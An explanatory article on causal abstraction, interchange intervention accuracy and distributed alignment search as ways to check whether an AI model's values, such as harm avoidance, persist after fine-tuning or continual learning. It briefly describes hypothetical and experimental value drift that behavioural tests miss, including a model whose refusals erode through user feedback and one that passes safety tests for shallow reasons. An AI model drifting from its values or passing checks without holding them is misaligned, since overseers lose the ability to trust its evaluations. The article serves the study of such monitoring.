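# Causal abstraction as a test of whether an AI system's values survive an update

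## What does it mean for an AI system to keep the same value after an update?

A value in an AI system is a standing disposition to weigh a certain kind of consideration when choosing what to do. For example, a system that values avoiding harm needs a stronger reason to act when acting would hurt someone. Developers try to instil such dispositions during training and test for them before release, but they keep changing the system afterwards. Anyone who relied on the tests will want to know whether the system still has the value after an update. It is not obvious what that means when the system consists of billions of numbers and the update has changed many of them.

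Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a small, readable description of causes and effects is true of a much larger system. Researchers use it mainly to check explanations of how neural networks compute their answers. The theory suggests that a value survives an update if the causal description that fitted the network before the update still fits it afterward. This test is indirect, and the case for it rests on how the two more obvious checks fail.

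### What an update changes

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input such as a typed question into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. The weights are the numbers that store what the network learned in training, and they stay fixed from one question to the next. The activations are the intermediate results that the network computes anew for each input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, explains that each layer of a transformer reads a shared running list of activations and adds its own output to it. The transformer is the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

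An update is any change to the network after some reference point, such as the day of a safety test. The most familiar kind is fine-tuning, a further and usually short round of training on chosen examples. Another is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Users normally don't see either happen. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which a developer trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates it and deploys it, then later trains and evaluates a successor. Outsiders may not notice the switch, since providers sometimes update a model without changing its name.

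Some update cycles are now very short. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model on its users' reactions. In each round, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from user interactions, turns them into reward signals, adjusts the weights and tests the result. In the limiting case, continual learning, the weights change while the model is serving users, with no separate training phase. The Oxford group illustrates the worry with an imaginary coding assistant whose users occasionally object when it refuses a request. The assistant learns that people who object usually have legitimate reasons, and over thousands of interactions it starts to refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it.

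A chatbot's "memory" differs from an update because it leaves the weights unchanged. When Claude recalls something from an earlier conversation, it looks the fact up in a separate database, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. Deleting the entry removes the information, but there is no comparable way to delete what an update has written into the weights.

### Same weights, same behaviour

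A criterion for keeping the same value has to allow the weights to change. Under the simplest criterion, which requires identical weights, every update would destroy every value, including an update that only teaches the model about a new software library.

Distance between weights is a poor guide to what a network does, so a test that allows small weight changes and flags only large ones doesn't work. *Position* (Glukhov, 2026), a paper on the identity of machine-learning models, gives the standard illustration. Reordering a layer's hidden units, the small computing elements between input and output, doesn't change the function the network computes, provided each unit's incoming and outgoing weights move with it. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings, and many of them would look like very different networks in a weight-by-weight comparison.

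Very small edits to a model's weights can also change its behaviour substantially. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) describes an experiment by Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at MIT in which a large model, GPT-6 Astra, edited 0.016% of a small model's weights. The small model's score on 500 maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. This was a change in measured skill rather than in a value, but the Oxford group notes that no barrier separates the weights behind safe behaviour from those behind capability. A rule that approved every edit of that size would therefore be a poor way to check that a value had survived.

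Perhaps a value persists as long as the system keeps making the same choices, even if its weights change. Most evaluations take roughly this approach. *Value Drifts* (2025), for instance, tracked the stances that language models expressed during training. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) defines a model's disposition as its stable tendencies to behave in particular ways, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown.

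The first difficulty is that evaluators can try only a finite number of inputs. Glukhov points out that testing can therefore show that two systems differ but never that they are equivalent, because they may differ on an untried input. Kaplan's experiment shows how this can happen. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With up to three-quarters of the advice harmful, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on correct advice. At 90%, the answers differed. The model's activations, however, had shifted steadily as the harmful share increased. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, leaving the weights unchanged, the answers also shifted in step with that share.

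This evidence comes from one small model in which Kaplan induced the drift on purpose. In the other model he tested, Llama 3.1 8B, which does not reason before answering, the answers and the internal readings moved together. Even in Qwen, a behavioural test exposed the change once Kaplan ran it under the right conditions. A defender of the behavioural criterion can fairly reply that the remedy is more and better tests.

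More tests of the same sort do not help when an update changes a model's reasons but not its choices. Suppose a model declines to give out a stranger's home address because the stranger might come to harm. After an update, it declines because the request resembles those in safety tests. The model still passes every safety test, because the requests in those tests all have that resemblance. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical input–output behaviour may carry out radically different computations, one relying on features that generalise and the other on a brittle shortcut. They add that when a model updates after deployment, the mechanism behind a behaviour may change without any sign in measured performance. If two models agreed on every possible input, their different reasons would not lead to different choices until the next update, but no evaluator can test every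 possible input.

Under the behavioural criterion, a value can also count as lost when the model still has it. For example, a model might learn that two common medicines are dangerous in combination and stop recommending them together. Its concern for harm led it to change its choices, but if keeping a value requires making the same choices, that concern would count as lost.

### Sameness of causal role

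Both criteria leave out how a consideration leads to a choice. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) places descriptions of a network on a scale. One end describes the weights and activations, where every causal fact is known but hardly any of it is intelligible. The other end records only which input produces which output. The middle is what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level, which describes the steps from input to output in terms a person can follow.

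At that level, one can ask what causes the system to register a fact about harm, and what that fact then changes inside the system. If an update leaves this role intact, the value has arguably survived, however many weights have changed. The Oxford group similarly proposes asking whether a model still has the mechanisms that implement refusal, instead of whether it still refuses. It compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected to the wheels. It also concedes that there are no mature methods for tracking such mechanisms through learning.

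One drawback of the proposal is that "the same value" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a description of the network. A causal role belongs to a description, and one network admits many descriptions, some with three variables and some with thousands. Glukhov argues that anyone who compares models across retraining must first say which differences count as irrelevant and at what level of detail the comparison holds, and this applies fully to comparing values.

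The descriptions in question are causal models. A causal model, in the definition of Geiger and colleagues, consists of a set of variables, a range of possibilities for each, and one function per variable that fixes it from the others. The function is the variable's mechanism. The variables that actually make a difference to it are its parents, so that for a variable X

X = F_X(parents of X).

Much of the literature uses "value" to mean what a variable equals. The text below uses "setting" instead and reserves "value" for dispositions such as harm avoidance. If a causal model has no loops, its mechanisms and the settings of its inputs determine the settings of all its other variables. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) calls the result the model's solution.

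An intervention overrides a mechanism. The simplest kind replaces a variable's function with a constant, so that the variable keeps that setting whatever its parents do, and one then works out what follows. Unlike a table of inputs and outputs, a causal model also specifies what would happen if an intermediate step went differently. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that a simple causal model accurately describes a network when it is consistent with the network's own causal structure. Researchers test this by intervening on both the model and the network and comparing the effects.

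### A toy agent and two updates

A small example shows the difficulty. An agent considers one action at a time and decides whether to take it. It sees the action's benefit, g, on a scale from 0 to 4, and a value h, which is 1 if the action would do harm and 0 otherwise. The harm may be physical or financial, but never both, and h is 1 in either case. The agent takes a harmless action if g is at least 1 and a harmful one only if g is at least 3.

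As a causal model this needs two more variables, a threshold t and the choice a:

- t = 1 if h = 0, and t = 3 if h = 1
- a = "act" if g ≥ t, and a = "refrain" otherwise

When a harmless action has a benefit of 2, the threshold t is 1, so the agent acts. If we intervene to hold t at 3, the agent refrains, even though the action is still harmless (h = 0). In this model, harm affects the choice only through the threshold, so raising the threshold directly has the same effect on the choice as harm would.

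Two developers each update a copy of the agent. Update A raises the threshold for harmful actions from 3 to 4. Update B leaves it at 3 for physical harm but makes the agent ignore financial harm, so the threshold for financially harmful actions falls to 1. The table gives the smallest benefit at which the agent acts.

| | Before | After update A | After update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
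| Physical harm | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Financial harm | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Counting changed choices does not distinguish update A from update B. Each changes the agent's choice in two of the fifteen possible cases (five levels of benefit for each of the three rows). After update A, the agent no longer does physical or financial harm for a benefit of 3. After update B, it now does financial harm for a benefit of 1 or 2. A tester who tried only physical harm would see no effect of update B, and one who left out cases with a benefit of 3 would miss update A. Asking which part of the model changed doesn't help either, because both updates rewrite the mechanism for t and leave the mechanism for a unchanged.

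Many people will feel that A preserves harm avoidance and B damages it. After A, both kinds of harm still count against acting, and count for more than before, whereas after B the agent will ruin someone financially for the smallest benefit on the scale. But how heavily a consideration weighs is surely part of a disposition to weigh it, and A makes the statement "harm raises the threshold to 3" false. The statement "physical harm raises the threshold to 3" is still true after B, so an evaluator who had only ever meant physical harm would find nothing missing. Someone stricter could say that neither agent has the original value, and someone more lenient that both do, because some harm still makes each agent more reluctant to act. Even complete knowledge of the agent's rules does not determine which update, if either, preserves harm avoidance.

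## When does a network implement a simpler causal model?

The toy agent's causal model was written out, but a trained network comes only with weights and activations. A developer who thinks that harm raises the network's threshold for acting therefore has to test whether that is true. Comparing outputs can't settle this, so researchers intervene on both the network and the proposed causal model and compare the effects. Causal abstraction defines precisely when those effects match.

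### Two routes to the same result

H is the small, high-level causal model, and L is the low-level network. L is also a causal model. Its variables are the network's activations, and the weights determine their mechanisms. Comparing L with H requires two translations. τ (tau) turns L's activations into settings of H's variables, and ω (omega) turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H.

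Starting from an intervention i on the network, there are then two ways to reach a high-level result:

1. Carry out i on the network, run it, and translate the activations with τ.
2. Translate i with ω, carry out the translated intervention on the high-level model, and run that.

H is an exact transformation of L if both routes end in the same place for every intervention that ω covers:

τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

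Here L_i is the network under the intervention i, and Solve returns the settings of all variables after the run. An ordinary input also counts as an intervention because it fixes the input variables, so the equation covers normal behaviour as well as behaviour under tampering. The definition also requires ω to respect inclusion, meaning that if one intervention on the network does everything another does and more, the same must be true of their translations. But ω doesn't have to translate every intervention. For example, setting neuron 4,017 to 2.6 may have no counterpart in a model about harm.

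Geiger and colleagues credit exact transformation to Rubenstein and colleagues (2017). Beckers and Halpern introduced a stricter form, constructive abstraction, in 2019. This early theory was about causal models in general, and scientists have applied it to weather patterns and human brains. Geiger and colleagues adapted it to neural networks by leaving out probability, because they treat a network as deterministic, and by widening the notion of an intervention. Interventions in the older theory replaced a variable's entire mechanism, which is too blunt when a single neuron carries parts of several concepts. Geiger and colleagues allow interventions that change a mechanism while keeping some of it in place.

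In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) restate the theory of causal abstraction using category theory, a branch of mathematics about structure and composition. They find that the same two-route condition underlies every version they examine. They also report that researchers have not yet agreed on which version suits which situation.

### Matching groups of neurons to variables

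Exact transformation puts few constraints on τ, so a high-level variable might depend in some complicated way on activations scattered through the network. Constructive abstraction rules this out by assigning each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups. A separate map for each group turns its activations into a value of the matching high-level variable. The high-level model omits activations that belong to no group.

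Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example small enough to check by hand. It uses a task that psychologists have set for infants and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs show the same relation. If both pairs match, or neither does, the answer is yes. If only one pair matches, the answer is no. The natural solution makes two same-or-different checks and then compares them. With four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1, it becomes a causal model with three further variables:

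- B1 = 1 if A1 = A2, and 0 otherwise
- B2 = 1 if A3 = A4, and 0 otherwise
- C = 1 if B1 = B2, and 0 otherwise

The network that implements it has four inputs (x1 to x4), two hidden layers of four units each, and one output, y. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and turns a negative total into zero, an operation called ReLU. The first hidden layer computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

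At most one of h1 and h2 is above zero, so their sum is the size of the difference within the first pair. Call it d1, and call the corresponding sum for the second pair d2. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(d1 − d2), ReLU(d2 − d1), d1 and d2. The output unit combines these four into

y = ReLU(|d1 − d2| − 0.99 × d1 − 0.99 × d2)

An output of zero means yes, and anything above zero means no. If exactly one pair differs, y is 0.01. In every other case y is 0, so the network solves the task. The minus signs are essential because with plus signs, y would be 1.98 when both pairs differ, which is the wrong answer.

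The alignment between the two models matches each input A to one input x, B1 to the group {h1, h2}, B2 to {h3, h4}, and C to y. B1 equals 1 when h1 and h2 are equal, and B2 does the same for h3 and h4. The second hidden layer matches nothing. Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment of this sort breaks down into three operations, and this one uses all three. It drops variables (the second hidden layer), merges variables (h1 and h2 become B1), and merges settings (all the activations of h1 and h2 reduce to "same" or "different").

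Constructive abstraction still constrains only the effects of interventions. Lorenz and Tull propose a stronger, mechanism-level version, in which each high-level mechanism must correspond to a particular piece of the network's machinery. They leave open how often the usual examples of abstraction meet this requirement.

### Interchange interventions

An evaluator cannot try every intervention on a large network, and most activations that one could impose would never arise in a real run. An interchange intervention instead uses activations from another run. The evaluator runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations of one part of the network. The evaluator then runs the network on a second input, the base, while holding that part at the recorded activations. Making the same swap in the high-level model gives a predicted output, which the evaluator compares with the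 network's output.

In one example with the same-or-different network, the base is (1, 1, 0, 1), the source is (0, 1, 0, 0), and we swap the first pair of hidden units, which matches B1.

| Run | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | y | Network's answer | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Base with the swap | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |

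The first pair of the base now registers as different, like the second, so the answer changes to yes, as the high-level model predicts. Neither input produces a yes by itself, so the swap cannot have worked by copying the source's answer.

The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of base and source for this swap, and the network agrees with the high-level model on all of them. If an evaluator had matched B1 to h1 alone, the network would still answer all 16 inputs correctly, but the swap would give the predicted output in only 176 of the 256 cases (69%), because h1 registers a difference only when x1 is the larger of the two. A swap that did nothing would agree in half of the cases.

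This share is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For a part Z of the network that matches a high-level variable X,

IIA = (1/n) × Σ 1[ L(b; Z ← Z(s)) = H(b; X ← X(s)) ]

The sum runs over the n pairs of base input b and source input s that the evaluator tries. L(b; Z ← Z(s)) is the network's output, translated into high-level terms, when it runs on b with Z set to its activations from s. H(b; X ← X(s)) is the high-level model's output after the matching swap. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is the rate at which the two models give the same answers, so a behavioural test is a weak special case of IIA.

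Because IIA is an average, it depends on which combinations the evaluator includes. Geiger and colleagues treat it as one of a family of measures that differ in how they compare results, which interventions are expected, and how they combine the comparisons into one number. In 2019, Beckers and colleagues proposed another, the largest discrepancy over all interventions. The choice between an average and a maximum matters for a property like harm avoidance, because an IIA of 95% could mean that the description fails occasionally on all kinds of requests, or that it fails on nearly every request where somebody might get hurt, if those make up 5% of the sample.

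### Rotating the activations

The hand-built network keeps its two checks in separate units. Training seldom produces anything so neat, and one neuron often takes part in several concepts at once. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that answers "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units are

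h1 = 0.94 × x1 − 0.34 × x2, h2 = 0.34 × x1 + 0.94 × x2

and it answers "true" if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8. The numbers are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer holds a copy of the inputs with the axes turned by 20 degrees.

Suppose an evaluator matches h1 to the first input. The base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's first input with the source's should give (1, 1) and the answer "true". But swapping h1 gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is under the limit, so the network answers "false".

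The evaluator can turn the axes back by using the combinations 0.94 × h1 + 0.34 × h2 and −0.34 × h1 + 0.94 × h2, which equal x1 and x2 apart from rounding. If the evaluator swaps the first combination and then converts the result back into h1 and h2, their sum is 1.88 and the network outputs "true". Only the coordinates used to describe the network have changed. The earlier failure was not evidence about the network, because the choice of coordinates was arbitrary.

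An alignment map is an invertible function that re-expresses a network's activations so that parts of them can match high-level variables. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues propose that a system implements a high-level model only if some alignment map translates the system into one that has that model as a constructive abstraction. They call this relation abstraction-under-translation.

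Invertibility is a weak requirement, as their own counterexample shows. The counterexample is a circuit for the same-or-different task with two intermediate variables, D1 and D2. D1 checks whether the first pair matches. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2, so D1 has no influence on the output. Yet keeping D1 and replacing D2 with a new variable that equals 1 when D1 and D2 agree turns the circuit exactly into the model with B1, B2 and C. Interventions become strange, however, because setting B1 to 1 now means fixing D1 at 1 and also rewiring D2 so that it compares only the last two inputs.

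Many people would deny that this circuit makes two checks and compares them. Geiger and colleagues find that intuition appealing, but they think the translation still provides real ways to control the circuit. They think predicting what a system will do on new inputs takes more than this, because a description in terms foreign to the system's own workings is a poor guide there. They also discuss a 2025 proof that, under mild conditions and with no limit on the translation, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it.

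In practice, researchers mostly allow only linear maps such as rotations. This restriction rests on the hypothesis that networks store concepts as directions in activation space. Researchers have found exceptions in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly.

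### Learning the rotation

In the example above, the correct rotation angle was known in advance. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the rotation for a layer with thousands of units. DAS learns the rotation R by gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections that also trains networks, while the network and the high-level model stay frozen.

The user first picks a place in the network, such as one layer, and a number k of dimensions for the variable. DAS then repeats the following steps:

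1. Run the network on a base b and a source s, and record the activations h(b) and h(s) at the chosen place.
2. Rotate both with R.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source.
4. Undo the rotation, put the result back into the base run, and let the network finish.
5. Compare the output with what the high-level model gives after the matching swap, and adjust R to reduce the gap.

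In symbols, if P keeps the first k coordinates and Q keeps the rest, the activations after the swap are

h* = R⁻¹( Q(R h(b)) + P(R h(s)) )

and DAS looks for the R that minimises

Σ CE( L(b; h ← h*), H(b; X ← X(s)) )

over all the base–source combinations in the training set. CE is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the answer it ought to give. It stands in for IIA, which jumps between right and wrong and so offers gradient descent no slope to follow.

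The choice of k affects the result. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the same-or-different task until it made no errors, then ran DAS on its first layer of 16 units. IIA was 88% with one dimension for each of the two checks, 97% with two and 100% with eight. Matching the checks to whole neurons instead gave at most 73%. The researchers also tested a rival high-level model that stores only the first object's identity and leaves the rest to the last step. This model also solves the task perfectly, but its IIA was at most 55%, close to chance, so the method can distinguish causal models with identical behaviour. These figures are somewhat flattering because they come from the best of three runs and from the same data used to learn the rotation.

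Geiger and colleagues also found a reason for caution when they ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which solve the task no better than chance. DAS could not raise IIA when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. A very large space of activations contains accidental structure, and a flexible enough search will find some of it.

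*Boundless DAS* removes the need to choose k. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, point out that a representation with 1,024 dimensions would in principle need 1,024 separate searches, one for each size. Their method learns where each variable's block of coordinates begins and ends. Each coordinate m gets a weight between 0 and 1 for each variable:

weight(m) = sigmoid((m − start)/β) × sigmoid((end − m)/β)

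The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so the weight is near 1 inside the block and near 0 outside it. At first the swap is partial, mixing base and source in proportion to the weights. As β shrinks during training, the edges of the block sharpen. For the final evaluation the weights are set to 0 or 1, so the swap is an ordinary one again.

The user still has to decide where in the network to look, and DAS must fit a separate rotation at every candidate place. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) shortens this search. It measures how swaps at many places change the output, compares these effects with those the high-level model predicts, and runs DAS only where the two are similar. On a multiple-choice task with Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, this cut the running time about twentyfold and kept accuracy close to that of the full search. For a model that changes every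 few hours, as Cursor's does, a speedup of that size may determine whether anyone runs the test.

### Price brackets in Alpaca

Wu and colleagues tried Boundless DAS on Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. They told it to say yes if an item cost between two given amounts and no otherwise. Alpaca got this right 85% of the time. They wrote four causal models that would each solve the task perfectly and asked which of them described what happens inside Alpaca.

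| High-level model | What the tested variables record | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper | 86% | about 50% |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the bracket | 70% | about 60% |
| Bracket identity | The two limits, stored as one interval | 72% | about 60% |

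The two boundary models fit about as well as they could, given that Alpaca itself is wrong 15% of the time and the high-level models never are. (IIA can exceed Alpaca's accuracy when a swap happens to put Alpaca into a better state.) The other two high-level models do little better than a random rotation. Each figure is the highest across all the layers and word positions tested, from the best of three runs, so the gaps between the rows are more reliable than the exact numbers.

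A rotation might fit its training examples by accident, so Wu and colleagues tested whether a rotation learned in one setting worked in another. For the left-boundary model, they learned a rotation with the bracket fixed at 5.49 to 8.49 dollars and reached an IIA of 94%. The same rotation reached 95% when they moved the bracket to 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. For the two-boundary model, IIA fell only from 86% to 83% when they put irrelevant text, written by GPT-4, before the instruction. It was also 83% when the instruction asked for "True" or "False" instead of yes or no. On 1,000 examples that Alpaca got wrong, IIA was still 71%, which suggests that Alpaca used the same boundary checks on those examples and the errors arose elsewhere.

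These transfer tests proved useful when Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to a randomly initialised network with the same architecture as Alpaca. IIA reached 69% in some places, roughly the score from always predicting the more common answer, but fell to zero on every transfer test.

This 2023 result is from a model that is weak by present standards, and comparing prices is very different from avoiding harm. It shows that the method can identify a causal variable in a general-purpose language model and find the same variable again after the wording changes, but the model's weights stayed the same between the tests.

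### What a high score supports

According to Wu and colleagues, an IIA of 100% justifies calling a high-level model a correct description of the network's causal structure, though perhaps not the only correct one. Chang and colleagues more cautiously argue that a high measured IIA supports a match between the model and the network on the combinations the evaluator tried, but doesn't by itself establish an exact or constructive abstraction.

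The guarded view is safer for real networks. An exact transformation requires the two routes to agree on every variable under every intervention that ω covers, whereas IIA compares only outputs on a sample. A person can check all 256 swaps of the first pair in the same-or-different network, but no sample of requests to a chatbot comes close to being complete. Low scores are also inconclusive. Wu and colleagues note that the variable may be present in a non-linear form that the search misses, or that nobody may have thought of the right high-level model.

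Even when the score is perfect, researchers can be wrong about what a variable represents. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. A high-level model with a variable for "the first word implies the second", as "dog" implies "mammal", reached an IIA of 100%. They then applied a second rotation to the part of the network matched to that variable, and it split almost perfectly into one piece for the identity of the first word and another for the identity of the second. That part was storing the two words, and the network had not yet computed the relation between them. When they ran the same test on the same-or-different network, the part that matched "the first pair is equal" did not split into the identities of the objects.

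The BERT result matters for values because a variable labelled "this would harm someone" might pass every swap in a test even if the matching part of the network recorded only certain words in the request. The two would agree on the tested requests but differ on a request that described harm in unfamiliar words. An update could also change how the network combines the recorded words without changing the record itself.

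Geiger and colleagues, in the paper on computational explanation, argue that the main question abstraction alone leaves open is whether a description holds beyond the inputs used to find it. They imagine a child who compares pairs of shapes and faces correctly. If she has learned to check for sameness, she should also be able to compare arrows that point up or down. If she fails, the test found at most sameness of shapes and faces. They also cite some encouraging evidence for language models. Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that locating causal variables with linear maps helped to predict how a model would handle new versions of a task, such as price comparisons in Turkish lira.

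An update makes the same problem harder, because the network changes as well as the inputs. Geiger and colleagues remark that explaining a system as it undergoes further learning and fine-tuning will generally require accounting for how it learns. IIA describes only one set of weights, so it contains no information about how the network learns.

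## Is a value a variable or a mechanism in such a model?

A causal model consists of variables and mechanisms, so anyone looking for harm avoidance in a network has to decide which of the two it is. The toy agent's model has a variable for harm, h, but none for caring about harm. We could add one, but first we need to establish what qualifies as a variable.

The usual answer comes from interventionism, an account of causation that the philosopher James Woodward set out in 2003. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) summarises it as follows: X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its settings, while every other variable stays fixed. The relation runs one way. For example, turning up a thermostat warms the room, but lighting a fire in the room doesn't turn the dial. In later papers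 on the choice of variables, Woodward adds that it should be possible to set each variable independently of the others, and that setting it should have definite effects.

The agent's h and t meet these conditions, as holding t at 3 in a harmless case showed. A variable V for "this agent avoids harm" is more awkward. If V is just a name for the fact that harm raises the threshold, nobody can set V to 0 and leave the mechanism for t as it was. To make V a variable in its own right, we have to write it into that mechanism:

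t = 1 + 2 × V × h

With V = 1 the thresholds are 1 and 3, as before. With V = 0 the threshold is 1 whether or not the action does harm.

### A setting that never changes

Woodward would accept V, since he asks only that an intervention be possible in principle. The statistician Paul Holland's slogan "no causation without manipulation" is stricter. Geiger and colleagues note in their paper on computational explanation that it concerns what people can manipulate in practice. Manipulating V in practice is a serious problem, because an interchange intervention copies a setting from another input, and a standing value is the same on every input.

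The toy agent has fifteen possible cases, which give 225 combinations of base and source. V is 1 in every case, so swapping it changes nothing and the high-level model predicts the base's own answer. Suppose an evaluator matches V to a unit whose activation is always 0.7. Swapping that activation also changes nothing, so the network gives the base's own answer and IIA is 100%. IIA would also be 100% for a unit with no connection to the output.

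In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues point out that swapping activations between inputs never affects behaviour when those activations are the same for every input, even where pushing them to a new level would. Their procedure for matching activations to high-level settings has the same problem, because it assigns settings only to activations that some input produces, and no input produces V = 0.

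The appraisal, an internal variable that registers a value-relevant fact about the case, does vary. In the toy agent, this variable is h. Suppose the base is a harmless action with a benefit of 2 and the source is a physically harmful action with a benefit of 4. The agent takes both actions. If we copy h from the source into the base, the threshold rises to 3 and the agent no longer takes the harmless action. The swap reveals harm avoidance even though no variable represents it, because the value shows in how the appraisal affects the choice.

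### Mechanism, context or parameter

This suggests treating harm avoidance as the mechanism that takes h to t or, if we leave the threshold out of the model, as the one that takes h and g to the choice. An evaluator tests a mechanism by going through the combinations of its inputs. The toy agent has ten combinations, and it should act in four of the five harmless ones and two of the five harmful ones.

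In a network, the evaluator can take h from one source and g from another and put both into a third run, since Geiger and colleagues' definition allows several sources. This helps because the exact trade-off shows only when a large benefit is combined with serious harm, and ordinary requests may seldom combine them. But the number of tests grows quickly with each added source. A version of the same-or-different task with three shapes has 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two.

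Testing all ten combinations in the toy agent would expose update A, after which the agent refrains from harmful actions with a benefit of 3. A less thorough test might miss a changed mechanism. In the paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues imagine changing one of the sameness checks into an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The two rules differ only when both inputs are 0, so a test that never included that pair would find no difference.

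Even a complete test of the combinations does not settle which mechanism an agent uses. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that IIA never examines the high-level model's variables, mechanisms or graph. Suppose a second agent keeps its threshold at 1 but subtracts 2 from the benefit of any harmful action. It acts if g − 2h ≥ 1, which is the same condition as g ≥ 1 + 2h, so no swap of h or g can distinguish it from the agent that raises its threshold. An evaluator would have to look for the threshold itself and swap that. Both agents give harm the same weight, so whether the difference matters depends on how detailed a description of the value should be.

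In a chatbot, the weight of harm may also depend on context. Many chatbots receive a system prompt, a text from the developer that precedes the user's message and may give the model a persona, or character to play. Suppose a careful prompt sets a variable c to 1, a reckless prompt sets it to 0, and the threshold is

t = 1 + 2 × c × h

This is the same formula as the one with V, except that the setting now varies from input to input, so interchange can test it directly. Suppose the base is a reckless prompt with a physically harmful action and a benefit of 2, and the source is a careful prompt with a harmless action and a benefit of 4. The agent acts in both runs. Copying c from the source into the base raises the threshold from 1 to 3, so the agent refrains.

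Most swaps of c should change nothing, because c matters only when there is harm to weigh. Muratore and Mathis deal with variables of this kind by adding a gate to the rule that predicts the answer. For example, swapping the continent a place belongs to should change the answer to a question about its continent but not the answer to a question about its language. A high score is easy to get if the test doesn't account for such cases. If the two prompts are equally common and every case of the toy agent is equally likely, swapping c should change the choice in only 2 of 15 combinations, so a part of the network with no influence on anything would have an IIA of 87%.

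A successful swap of c shows that the network records which persona it has and that this record determines how much weight the network gives to harm. It doesn't show how the network behaves without a prompt. An update could change that default from careful to reckless, and a test that always supplied a prompt would miss the change. Also, c may not be the right thing to look for, because a model that weighs harm only when a prompt tells it to has a standing disposition to follow prompts, which is a different value from harm avoidance.

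A third possibility is that the value is a parameter, a fixed number inside a mechanism, such as w in

t = 1 + w × h

Here w is 2 on every input, and update A makes it 3. Changing w means replacing the mechanism. An intervention that only holds a variable at one setting cannot do this, but the generalised interventions in *Causal Abstraction* can. Geiger and colleagues give an example with a digit X and a variable Y that is true if X is above 5. A hard intervention holds Y at "true". A soft intervention gives Y a new rule, such as "true if X is 5 or less". An interventional transforms whatever rule Y already has, for example by negating it. Negating the rule twice restores the original, whereas imposing the same new rule twice has the same effect as imposing it once.

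They also prove that soft interventions combine in the same way as hard ones. Replacing two different mechanisms gives the same result in either order, and replacing the same mechanism twice leaves only the second replacement in effect. We can therefore treat the candidate mechanisms for t, such as 1 + 2h and 1 + 3h, as the settings of a new variable. Mathematically, a mechanism becomes a variable as soon as we allow interventions that replace it. V was a variable of this kind, with the settings "harm raises the threshold" and "harm makes no difference".

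It is less clear how to carry out the matching replacement in a network. One way is to change the weights, as an update does, so the parameter view suits comparisons between a model and its successor. Another is activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations in every run. Steering can change parts of the network that are the same for every input, where swaps have no effect. Muratore and Mathis learned directions in activation space that let them request a particular answer without a source input, and this worked for 94.8% of the requests held out from training. The requests concerned answers to questions rather than values, but the result shows that an evaluator does not need an input that produces the desired setting.

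Steering may work without showing how the network normally decides. Geiger and colleagues warn that an analysis without interchange interventions may show how to control a network's reasoning but won't show how it reasons. Muratore and Mathis likewise cite work finding that the directions that reveal a concept differ from those that change it. If adding certain numbers makes a chatbot more cautious, they may be acting on something other than what makes it cautious in ordinary runs.

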